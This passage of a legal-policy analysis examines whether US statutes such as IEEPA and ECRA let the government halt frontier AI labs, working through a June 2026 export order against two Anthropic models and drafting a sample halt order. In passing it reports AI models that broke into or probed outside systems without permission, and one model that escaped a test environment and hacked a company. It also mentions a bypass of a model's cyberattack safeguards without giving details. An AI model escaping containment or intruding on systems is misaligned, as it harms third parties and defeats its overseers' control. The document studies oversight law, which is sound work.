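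In either version, the lab could also argue that stopping its work does not meet IEEPA's requirement to "deal with" the threat of foreign theft. This argument would probably fail. A federal court called that requirement "a low bar" in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*, a 2025 sanctions case, and the Supreme Court did not raise it in the tariff case.

### Later rulings in 2026

In May, a judge in Washington, D.C., suspended an IEEPA measure that was not a tariff, but he did not use the Supreme Court's reasoning. The government had sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories, for urging the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israeli officials and American companies' executives. Her husband and her daughter, a US citizen, sued and won a preliminary injunction on May 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *UN Rapporteur's Family Gets Early Relief From Trump Sanctions*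 (2026).

Judge Richard Leon of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), found that the government was probably violating the First Amendment by punishing Albanese for her opinions. He therefore did not decide whether the sanctions exceeded IEEPA. An AI company might use his ruling if a president tried to shut down a chatbot because of its political answers, but the ruling would be much less useful against an order based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

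A ruling in August applied the tariff decision more directly. Goods worth up to $800 used to enter the country duty-free under the de minimis exemption. Trump used IEEPA to suspend the exemption for all countries from August 29, 2025, and kept it suspended after losing the tariff case. Detroit Axle, a car parts distributor, argued that removing an exemption from tariffs was the same as imposing a tariff.

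In *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com* (2026), the US Court of International Trade ruled for the government over Trump's suspension of the duty exemption for low-value shipments. IEEPA lets the president "nullify" or "void" the exercise of any privilege involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the customs statute calls the exemption a privilege. The three judges reasoned that the goods would face the duties that already applied to more expensive shipments, so Trump was not setting a new tariff. They added that he was not claiming the unlimited power that had troubled the Supreme Court.

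Detroit Axle had argued that IEEPA's phrase "right, power, or privilege" covers only ordinary rights to own and control property, but the judges refused to add that limit. A lab's right to run its own chips is one of those ordinary rights, so even Detroit Axle's narrower reading would have let the president void it if a foreigner had an interest in the chips. The ruling shows that courts will still read IEEPA's other verbs broadly after the tariff case. But it concerned imported goods, so it offers no guidance on how slight a foreign interest can be. Trump also had some support from Congress, which had already voted to repeal the exemption starting in July 2027. A House committee had written that the repeal did not undermine his earlier restrictions.

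The US Court of International Trade also rejected Detroit Axle's claim that the agencies had acted arbitrarily in ending the exemption. It held that the usual law on arbitrary agency action did not apply because the agencies were only carrying out the president's instructions. This second holding could matter more to an AI lab than the first. In the TikTok case, by contrast, Judge Nichols had faulted the Commerce Department for ignoring an obvious alternative to a ban. A president who wrote the terms of an AI halt himself, and left the agencies no choices to make, might avoid that kind of challenge.

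## The June 2026 order that took two American models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce acted under ECRA, the permanent export-control statute, rather than IEEPA, so the order is not a precedent for how far IEEPA reaches. But it is relevant to what an IEEPA order could achieve in practice, because Americans lost access to the models under a rule that restricted only foreign persons.

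### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users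 had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not the company's older models, which stayed online.

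Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. Fable 5 remained under the license requirement until June 30, when he withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

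According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's withdrawal letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Unlike the conditions Commerce can set under the supply-chain program, the commitments covered American models that had no foreign component and that Anthropic had not yet released.

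### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Commerce usually controls exports through published rules that list items, destinations and uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for something the company could previously export without one. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment period. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

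Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert said the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

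The second provision fits the order badly. A Canadian programmer has no obvious link to Russian military intelligence, but still needed a license. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person. Commerce could argue that a hostile intelligence service would open an account through someone in a friendly country. That might justify checks on suspicious customers everywhere, but it is weak support for requiring a license for every foreign person.

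The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, her employer has exported the code to India. The rule would not apply if she held a green card.

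In this respect, ECRA restricts access for more people in American workplaces than the bulk data rule does. A Chinese citizen living in Boston is a U.S. person under the data rule, but the deemed-export rule treats her as a foreign person unless she has permanent residence or a comparable protected status.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

When a user types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer, the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, so it is unclear what crosses a border or passes to a foreign person. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model.

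The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have restricted the foreign employees who handle them without affecting ordinary users.

Some outputs might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use other items. Detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could count, for example. But Lutnick placed controls on the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone build. The bureau has also said that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer does not exist until someone requests it.

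That leaves use of the running model, which Anthropic understood the letter to cover. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that calling this use a release is "a considerable stretch", since the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's earlier opinions on cloud services support the same conclusion, because they exclude remote use if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on that assumption.

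Commerce's best answer is that selling access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, in which a foreign lab sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this, which would have been awkward for the company in court.

The blog essay replies by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the translated version of a program's source code that computers run and people can hardly read. Someone with enough patience can work backward from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release of technology, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer one either.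 This argument helps most with foreigners inside the country, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

Distillation also takes a very large number of questions. The risk of it could justify limits on heavy users, or on customers connected to rival labs, but it does little to justify banning a Canadian who uses the model to fix bugs. Under the regulations as they stood, Anthropic probably had the better argument about access, but Commerce had the better one about Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked with the weights.

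Commerce could rewrite its definition of a release, but judges would decide for themselves whether ECRA allows the new one. The department did not change the definition in its November 2026 rule on remote computing, which is a small sign that it was not confident in the theory behind the June letter.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls (Fortune, 2026). Sacks thought the weakness could give users something close to a cyber weapon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export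 controls (Lawrence, 2026).

Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On that view, the order gave the government time to prepare, since even a modest increase in attackers' abilities could matter if government networks were unready.

Anthropic thought the evidence did not justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said no tester had found a general way to unlock the model's hacking abilities, and it doubted that any developer could make perfect safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. After two more weeks of testing, it reported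 that several less capable models, including competitors' models, could find the same flaws.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company said government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

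The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that anyone could already use, while the officials worried about the other capabilities its safeguards were meant to block, since Fable 5 was built on a model with exceptional hacking skills. A small gap in the safeguards might be harmless in itself but still be a sign of a larger one. Outsiders cannot judge whether the government had evidence of a larger gap, because it published none.

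Before the order, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review license applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their approval. When a member of Congress asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which was done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

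Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask whether he could bypass other agencies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they pointed out that section 4817(b)(2) of ECRA sets out an interagency process and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's answer covers the use of a letter as a procedure under the regulations, but it does not obviously cover the power to control a new technology, which Lutnick also relied on. A company that sued over a similar letter would have a reasonable argument on that point, though winning might only make the government follow the process and then reissue the order.

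### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated over the order rather than suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "existential" because a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up later.

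MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion asked for a preliminary injunction and argued that the order exceeded what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, allow. The IEEPA claim looks odd, since Lutnick had not relied on that statute, but Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA protects. Section 4821 of ECRA weakened the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, because it exempts export-control decisions from most of that law, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion's most promising argument was probably its simplest, that Commerce had no power over remote access.

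No judge ruled on the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. In 2020, WeChat's users got an injunction about six weeks after Trump's order. A government that lifts its order after 18 days can avoid a ruling from even a fast court and use the same legal theory again.

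### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It did so at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company shared the partners' names with the government and said such a process should not become the long-term default. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials were to approve customers case by case. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

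The request directly kept most Americans from using the models, rather than doing so as a side effect of a rule about foreigners. Commerce could hardly have ordered that under ECRA, and under IEEPA the president would have needed a foreign interest in the models. A voluntary agreement requires neither an export nor a foreign interest, and it leaves no order for a court to review.

Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models in an executive order on June 2. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created such a system anyway, because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI described its decision as a short-term step toward a wider release, and it may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But Kessler gave the argument some support in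 July when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

If the threat did influence OpenAI, the government used its power over foreign sales to limit domestic ones. A president could threaten to use IEEPA in the same way. A lab might delay a release at home to protect its foreign revenue, even if it was confident that no court would uphold an order about American users.

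### Would IEEPA have been a better basis?

The Harvard Law Review blog essay concludes that using IEEPA instead would have been "even shakier". As the essay acknowledges, IEEPA does have one advantage. Its test is a foreign interest in property, so the government would not need to show that an answer to a prompt is an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

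| | ECRA | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Not needed | Needed |
| Foreign link | An export, or a release to a foreign person | A foreign interest in the property |
| A foreign customer's remote use | Doubtful under Commerce's past opinions | Probably covered, through the customer's contract |
| Protection for information | Exempts published and widely disseminated software | Exempts imports and exports of informational materials |
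| Americans' use at home | Not an export | Covered only if a foreigner has an interest in the model or service |

The essay gives three objections to IEEPA. First, the informational-materials exception might protect a model's answers. Second, Executive Order 13873 targets imports, while Fable 5 was an American export. Third, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

A president could get around the last two. He could issue a new order about foreign access to American models, perhaps under the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, which fits this danger much better than Order 13873. He could also name the company in the order himself, without needing a private letter from an agency. But he cannot remove the informational-materials exception, because Congress put it in the statute. The government would have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answers fall outside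 it, perhaps by relying on the Justice Department's narrow definition in the data rule.

So IEEPA looks like a stronger basis than ECRA for controlling remote access, but a weaker one for restricting what a model tells people. The choice of statute made little difference to Anthropic's American customers, because a ban on foreign access under either one would have left the company with the same problem of telling foreign users from others.

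### What the order left running

The order did not stop Anthropic from training models. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick controlled sending a model out of the country, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. A training run in the United States by people entitled to work with the technology involves none of these acts. Lutnick also did not forbid the company's American employees to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for work on their successors. Anthropic continued development during the shutdown, when it trained the new safety filter.

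The restriction on foreign employees came closest to the company's internal work. If a third of a lab's researchers were foreigners on work visas, such an order would bar them from handling the covered model's weights and, on Commerce's broad reading, even from asking the model to check their code. Rozenshtein warned that the restriction might exclude the people the company needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5 after two weeks, but an order that lasted longer could slow a lab considerably.

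It would still slow the work rather than halt it. The lab could reassign the work to Americans and permanent residents, or start training a new model that the order did not name. Commerce could extend its controls to the new model too, but again only by restricting who could have access to it, so an all-American team could continue.

### Whether nationality checks would protect American users

Americans lost Fable 5 because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time. Lutnick did not require the company to cut Americans off. If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans at home that Friday night. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

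The company could check an individual subscriber fairly easily by asking for proof of citizenship or permanent residence once, when the person opened the account. As under the proposed cloud rule, it would have to ask Americans too, and some of them would refuse to send a passport or would have no suitable document at hand.

Location would matter as well as nationality. Lutnick's wording covered exports to any destination, so if using the model counts as an export, an American on vacation in Paris might need a license too. A check of IP addresses would show that she was abroad, unless she disguised her location, but it would not show that a student in Chicago was French.

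Business customers would have been harder to screen. Legion would have had to separate its Canadian developers from its American ones and keep the Canadians out of any tool that used Fable 5. Many companies also build the model into products for their own customers. Anthropic never deals with those users, so it would have had to make each company verify them. A small software company might have decided that the checks cost more than the model was worth.

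Better checks would therefore remove most, but not all, of the spillover. How much remained would depend partly on how the government treated mistakes. A cautious developer might shut the model down again if Commerce threatened prosecution whenever a foreigner used a borrowed account. If Commerce accepted reasonable precautions, the developer could keep most of its American business, and the government would need some other power to cut off Americans' access to the model.

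## What the cases share, tested on a sample halt order

In all of the following cases the government restricted Americans, or proposed to, and could point to a foreign party or to foreign goods.

| Case | Foreign element | Who was bound | Act controlled | Statute | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked charities, 2001–2012 | Foreign leaders, beneficiaries or parent network | Four American charities and anyone dealing with them | All dealings in their property | IEEPA | Foreign interest accepted; two charities won on procedure |
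| TikTok and WeChat orders, 2020 | Chinese owners | App stores and hosting companies | Distributing and running the apps | IEEPA | Three courts stopped them |
| TikTok act, 2024 | Chinese owner | App stores and hosting companies | Distributing and running the app | Its own statute | Upheld |
| Cloud rule, proposed 2024 | Foreign customers | American cloud providers | Reporting training runs; serving hackers | IEEPA | Never in force |
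| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | Russian parent and software | Kaspersky's American company and resellers | Selling and updating the software | IEEPA | No known ruling |
| Outbound investment rule, 2025 | Chinese companies | American investors | Buying stakes and forming ventures | IEEPA, with its own statute since December 2025 | No known ruling |
| Connected-car rule, 2025 | Chinese or Russian suppliers and owners | Carmakers and importers | Importing parts and selling cars | IEEPA | No known ruling |
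| Bulk data rule, 2025 | People and companies tied to six countries | American companies holding the data | Giving access to the data | IEEPA | No known ruling |
| Tariffs, 2025 | Imported goods | Importers | Importing without paying the duty | IEEPA | Struck down |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | Foreign users and staff | Anthropic | Releasing two models to foreigners | ECRA | Withdrawn before a ruling |

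Most of the technology rules leave the American company an alternative. A reseller can drop Kaspersky, a carmaker can change its modem supplier, and a venture fund can invest somewhere else. The blocked charities had no alternative, because the Treasury froze everything they owned. A halt order would have to be as total as a charity freeze, but it would apply to a company whose foreign ties look more like a carmaker's.

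No judge in these cases rejected the government's claim that a foreigner had an interest in the property. The challengers who won relied on IEEPA's exceptions, the First Amendment, unfair procedure or the meaning of "regulate". That record overstates how readily courts accept such claims, because the foreign interest was usually obvious. The government has lost at least once when the interest was doubtful, in the 1992 Denver case over an Iraqi down payment.

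### A sample order and its grades

Suppose the president wants to halt an American lab that has some foreign shareholders, customers abroad, and a mix of owned and rented data centers. In plain words, his order might read:

1. Foreign governments are trying to steal the lab's frontier models and use them to attack the United States. This is an unusual and extraordinary threat, and the president declares a national emergency.
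2. The lab may not give any foreign person access to its models.
3. The lab may not give anyone in the United States access to them either.
4. The lab may not buy or import AI chips made abroad.
5. The lab may not train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
6. The lab may not use its existing frontier models internally, except to test their safety.
7. These bans cover any property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, including an indirect interest through shares, loans or contracts.
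8. The Commerce Department may license exceptions. The order ends after 180 days unless the president renews it.

Clauses 2 to 6 correspond to the five acts of a halt, and their legal support varies enormously.

| Act | Nearest precedent | Legal step still missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| End foreign access | Treasury limits on cloud services to Russia | A ruling that a model's answers are not protected informational materials | Fairly strong |
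| End American access | The Kaspersky ban | A foreign interest in an American model or service | Weak |
| Stop the supply of chips | IEEPA import bans, such as the one on Sierra Leone's diamonds | Little, if the chips have not yet been delivered | Strong |
| Stop a training run | The proposed cloud rule and the charity freezes | A foreign interest in the machines, data or model, and a first use of IEEPA for this purpose | Fair on foreign-owned machines, weak on the lab's own |
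| Stop internal use | The charity freezes | A foreign interest in the weights or in the machines that run them | Very weak on the lab's own machines |

The government has the strongest legal support for the actions that would slow a lab least. Even if the government took them, the lab could still train its next model on the chips it has.

### Whether losing control of a model is a foreign threat

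The threat in clause 1 is foreign thieves, but a president who wanted to halt a lab in late 2026 might worry more that its models would escape control. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites.

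The victim in the Australian case is foreign, but the test in section 1701 of IEEPA is where the threat has its source, and an American company built the model and ran it. The government could argue that an escaped model might copy itself to servers abroad and attack from there, but the order would target an earlier stage of the danger, in Texas. Judges might defer to the president even on this point, but he has no reason to take the risk when he can cite a threat that is plainly foreign.

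Theft is the safest threat to declare. It comes from abroad and concerns the lab's own models, and a halt would probably meet the low standard courts have set for dealing with a declared threat.

Foreign misuse is just as clearly a foreign threat, and the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking already covers part of it. The threat of misuse justifies clause 2 well but clauses 5 and 6 much less, since foreigners cannot misuse a model that only the lab's engineers can reach unless they steal it.

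Rivalry with China is the hardest threat to use as a reason to stop an American lab. A Chinese lab that built a dangerous model or lost control of one would pose a foreign threat, but halting its American competitor would leave the Chinese lab free to continue. The president would have to say that Chinese labs depend on copying American ones, much as Biden found that American investment was worsening a Chinese threat.

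Rivalry with China would be a better reason for a halt order if the two governments agreed that both would stop. The American halt would then help deal with the foreign danger by securing the Chinese one. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court let a president use IEEPA to carry out his side of a bargain with Iran. But the property in that case was Iranian, and an agreement with Beijing would not give anyone in China an interest in a Texas lab's computers.

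Citing theft is also risky if the president is widely known to be worried about something else. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason seemed contrived. That case concerned an agency, and courts have been much more reluctant to question the motives behind a president's own findings. The lab would still quote his speeches warning about AI escaping human control as evidence of his real motive.

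### The other clauses

Apart from the informational-materials exception, clause 2 is the easiest to defend. The government could strengthen it by banning the paid service but not free, published material.

The best argument for clause 3 is that the government cannot enforce clause 2 without it. Anthropic cut off Americans in June because it could not tell them from foreigners, and a foreign intelligence service could open an account in an American's name. But when Commerce faced the same problem in its cloud proposal, it asked American customers only for information. A court would probably ask why identity checks were not enough, and a lab that already had them would be well prepared for that question.

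Clause 4 goes too far by banning purchases as well as imports. The president could easily stop a shipment from Taiwan, but normally could not stop the sale of a chip that an American company owns and keeps in an American warehouse.

The compute threshold in clause 5 comes from Biden's 2023 order on AI. It identifies large training runs but doesn't establish a foreign interest, so the government would have to rely on clause 7 for that.

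Under clause 7, the lab could go on training if its lawyers concluded that no foreigner had an interest in its machines, because the order would not apply to a run on those machines. If a court later disagreed, the lab could owe twice the value of the transaction, and the government might prosecute executives who had gone ahead. Most labs would stop training and sue. A vague order could therefore halt a training run for as long as the lawsuit lasted, even if the president had no power to halt it.

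The president's power to define terms under IEEPA would help him defend clause 7, but he cannot use a definition to reach property that Congress left out.

The exception for safety tests in clause 6 makes the order more sensible, but it does not create a foreign interest in the weights or the machines.

Clause 8 would help the government in court, since Chief Justice Roberts objected to tariffs without limits on their size or duration. It would help even more in negotiations. Commerce could offer to let training resume if the lab accepted outside audits, and a lab that was falling further behind its competitors every week might agree to terms that no judge would let the president impose.

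### The foreign ties of real labs

The order depends on foreigners having interests in the lab's property, and the leading American labs have many foreign connections. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese company. However, owning a share in a lab is not the same as having an interest in its chips.

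Foreign suppliers may matter more than foreign shareholders. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its American data-center venture, in January 2025, it named SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the first equity funders. That September it announced a site in Milam County, Texas, to be developed with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. If a Japanese-owned company owns the building or power equipment that a training run needs, the government has a much better claim than it would have through a shareholder. In the Kaspersky case, the government counted a foreign parent's ownership as part of the foreign interest.

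Foreign customers and staff do not normally gain an interest in the model through their contracts or jobs, although employees who receive shares are also shareholders. A foreign chief executive could be more of a problem because of the KindHearts ruling.

A lab could drop some of these ties much faster than others. It could drop customers almost at once, as Anthropic did within hours in June. It could replace a foreign executive or move foreign researchers to other work within weeks, though this would set the research back somewhat. Leaving a foreign-owned data center would take much longer, possibly longer than a 180-day order would last, because few other sites have enough chips for a frontier run and other labs want those sites too.

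Foreign investors would be the slowest and most expensive to remove. Someone would have to buy SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, for example, and few American buyers could afford it. The president could also forbid the sale or require a license for it under IEEPA, because buying shares from a Japanese company is a transaction in foreign-held property. He would then be preserving the foreign tie he was using to justify control over the lab. A judge might find that hard to accept, but the statute doesn't clearly rule it out.

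The foreign ties that would matter most in court are therefore mostly ones a lab could end, given enough time. Foreign shareholders are harder to remove, but the government's argument based on them is its weakest. A lab that expected a halt order would benefit from moving its training onto American-owned machines first.

### Three views of how far IEEPA reaches

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, makes the best case for a limited use of IEEPA. Its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which treats Biden's 2023 AI order as still in force, concludes, in short, that the government would need new legislation to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier systems. But the memo includes IEEPA among the more promising existing laws, behind the Defense Production Act and export controls.

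LawAI suggests a partial licensing system based on foreign transactions. The government could make American labs pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and make foreign companies take safety and security measures before selling AI in the United States. LawAI warns that this depends on how courts read the informational-materials exception, and that nobody knows whether the exception covers things like sending a model's weights overseas.

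This plan is attractive because the government would not have to make any argument about shareholders. A subscription sold in France is a foreign transaction on any reading. The government would still learn about the model Americans use from the evaluation, since a lab normally sells the same one in both countries. But a lab that failed could keep training models and selling them in the United States, so LawAI's plan would help the government inspect frontier models but do little to help a president stop one.

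Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, AI policy researchers writing for the legal website Lawfare, are more skeptical. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a system in which labs would give the government access to new models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote that using IEEPA to make American companies submit to such a review would stretch the law, and that courts "would likely not condone" it. They preferred voluntary testing in the two or three weeks before a release.

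They dismissed IEEPA briefly without spelling out their reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A mandatory review would cover an American company's release of its own model to American customers. The House committee said in 1977 that the act would not reach purely domestic transactions, and three justices have since said that Congress must clearly authorize a power of this size.

LawAI and the Lawfare article can both be right, because LawAI's approach would require licenses for foreign sales, while the article discusses a review of all releases. Their positions would conflict over a rule that formally covered only foreign sales but in practice delayed every release. A lab that does not want to run two versions of its business might hold back a model at home until it had a license to sell it abroad.

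The case for a much wider reach rests on the text. Congress let the president prohibit the "use" of property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and it did not say how large or direct the interest had to be. A government lawyer would add that the act limits the president's power in other ways. The president needs a foreign threat, a declared emergency and a measure that deals with the threat, and must respect the act's exceptions. On this view, judges have no reason to read another limit into the word "any".

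This argument would be stronger if IEEPA's other limits constrained the president. Courts rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency or examine closely whether his measure fits it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop him. The statute's exceptions do not protect a training run. If every company with a foreign shareholder also met the property-interest condition, almost nothing in IEEPA would limit the president's power to foreign commerce. This is the main reason to expect a court to side with a lab that trains on its own machines.

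### Precedents and administrative tools

An earlier rule can help a president in court, as a precedent, or in practice, by giving the government the staff, definitions and information that a halt would need. People who call the IEEPA technology rules a "stepping stone" to a halt may mean either, and a rule can help in one way without helping in the other.

The Treasury's outbound investment rule is a poor precedent for stopping a Texas lab, but it sets out how to count the compute in a model distilled from a larger one. Anyone drafting clause 5 could copy its definitions. The Justice Department has a working template for yearly audits. Commerce has an office for reviewing technology suppliers and has shown that it can deliver an order to a lab in an afternoon.

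The government would learn little about American labs from these IEEPA programs. The Treasury learns about Chinese companies that Americans want to fund, and the Justice Department learns about data that foreigners might see. Neither would learn from them that a lab in Texas had started a large training run.

The administration has learned more through arrangements that need no foreign nexus. In June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI. Heath (2026) writes in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework it was using. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

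On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed an accord on model safety. Lau and colleagues report that the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. A president could use those findings to decide which lab to halt and when, but a lab's promise to accept auditors would not give him legal authority to stop its training.

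The nearest thing to a halt so far was voluntary. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to slow down, and four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had coordinated the slowdown in violation of antitrust law.

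LawAI points to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which could help with that problem. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The memo says such agreements could cover a pause in larger training runs. This would be a much safer basis for a joint halt than IEEPA if the labs were willing, but it would be no use against a lab that refused.

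Administrative practice can become legal support, since several justices in the tariff case counted the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff against the president. If Commerce licensed foreign AI sales under IEEPA for ten years, it could cite those years in court as good evidence that it may license such sales. It would still have no evidence that it may stop a training run.

### Two bills that need no foreign nexus

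On July 23, 2026, members of both parties introduced two House bills that would let the government act against a dangerous American AI model without finding a foreign interest.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office cited the Anthropic order, complaining that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also cited an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

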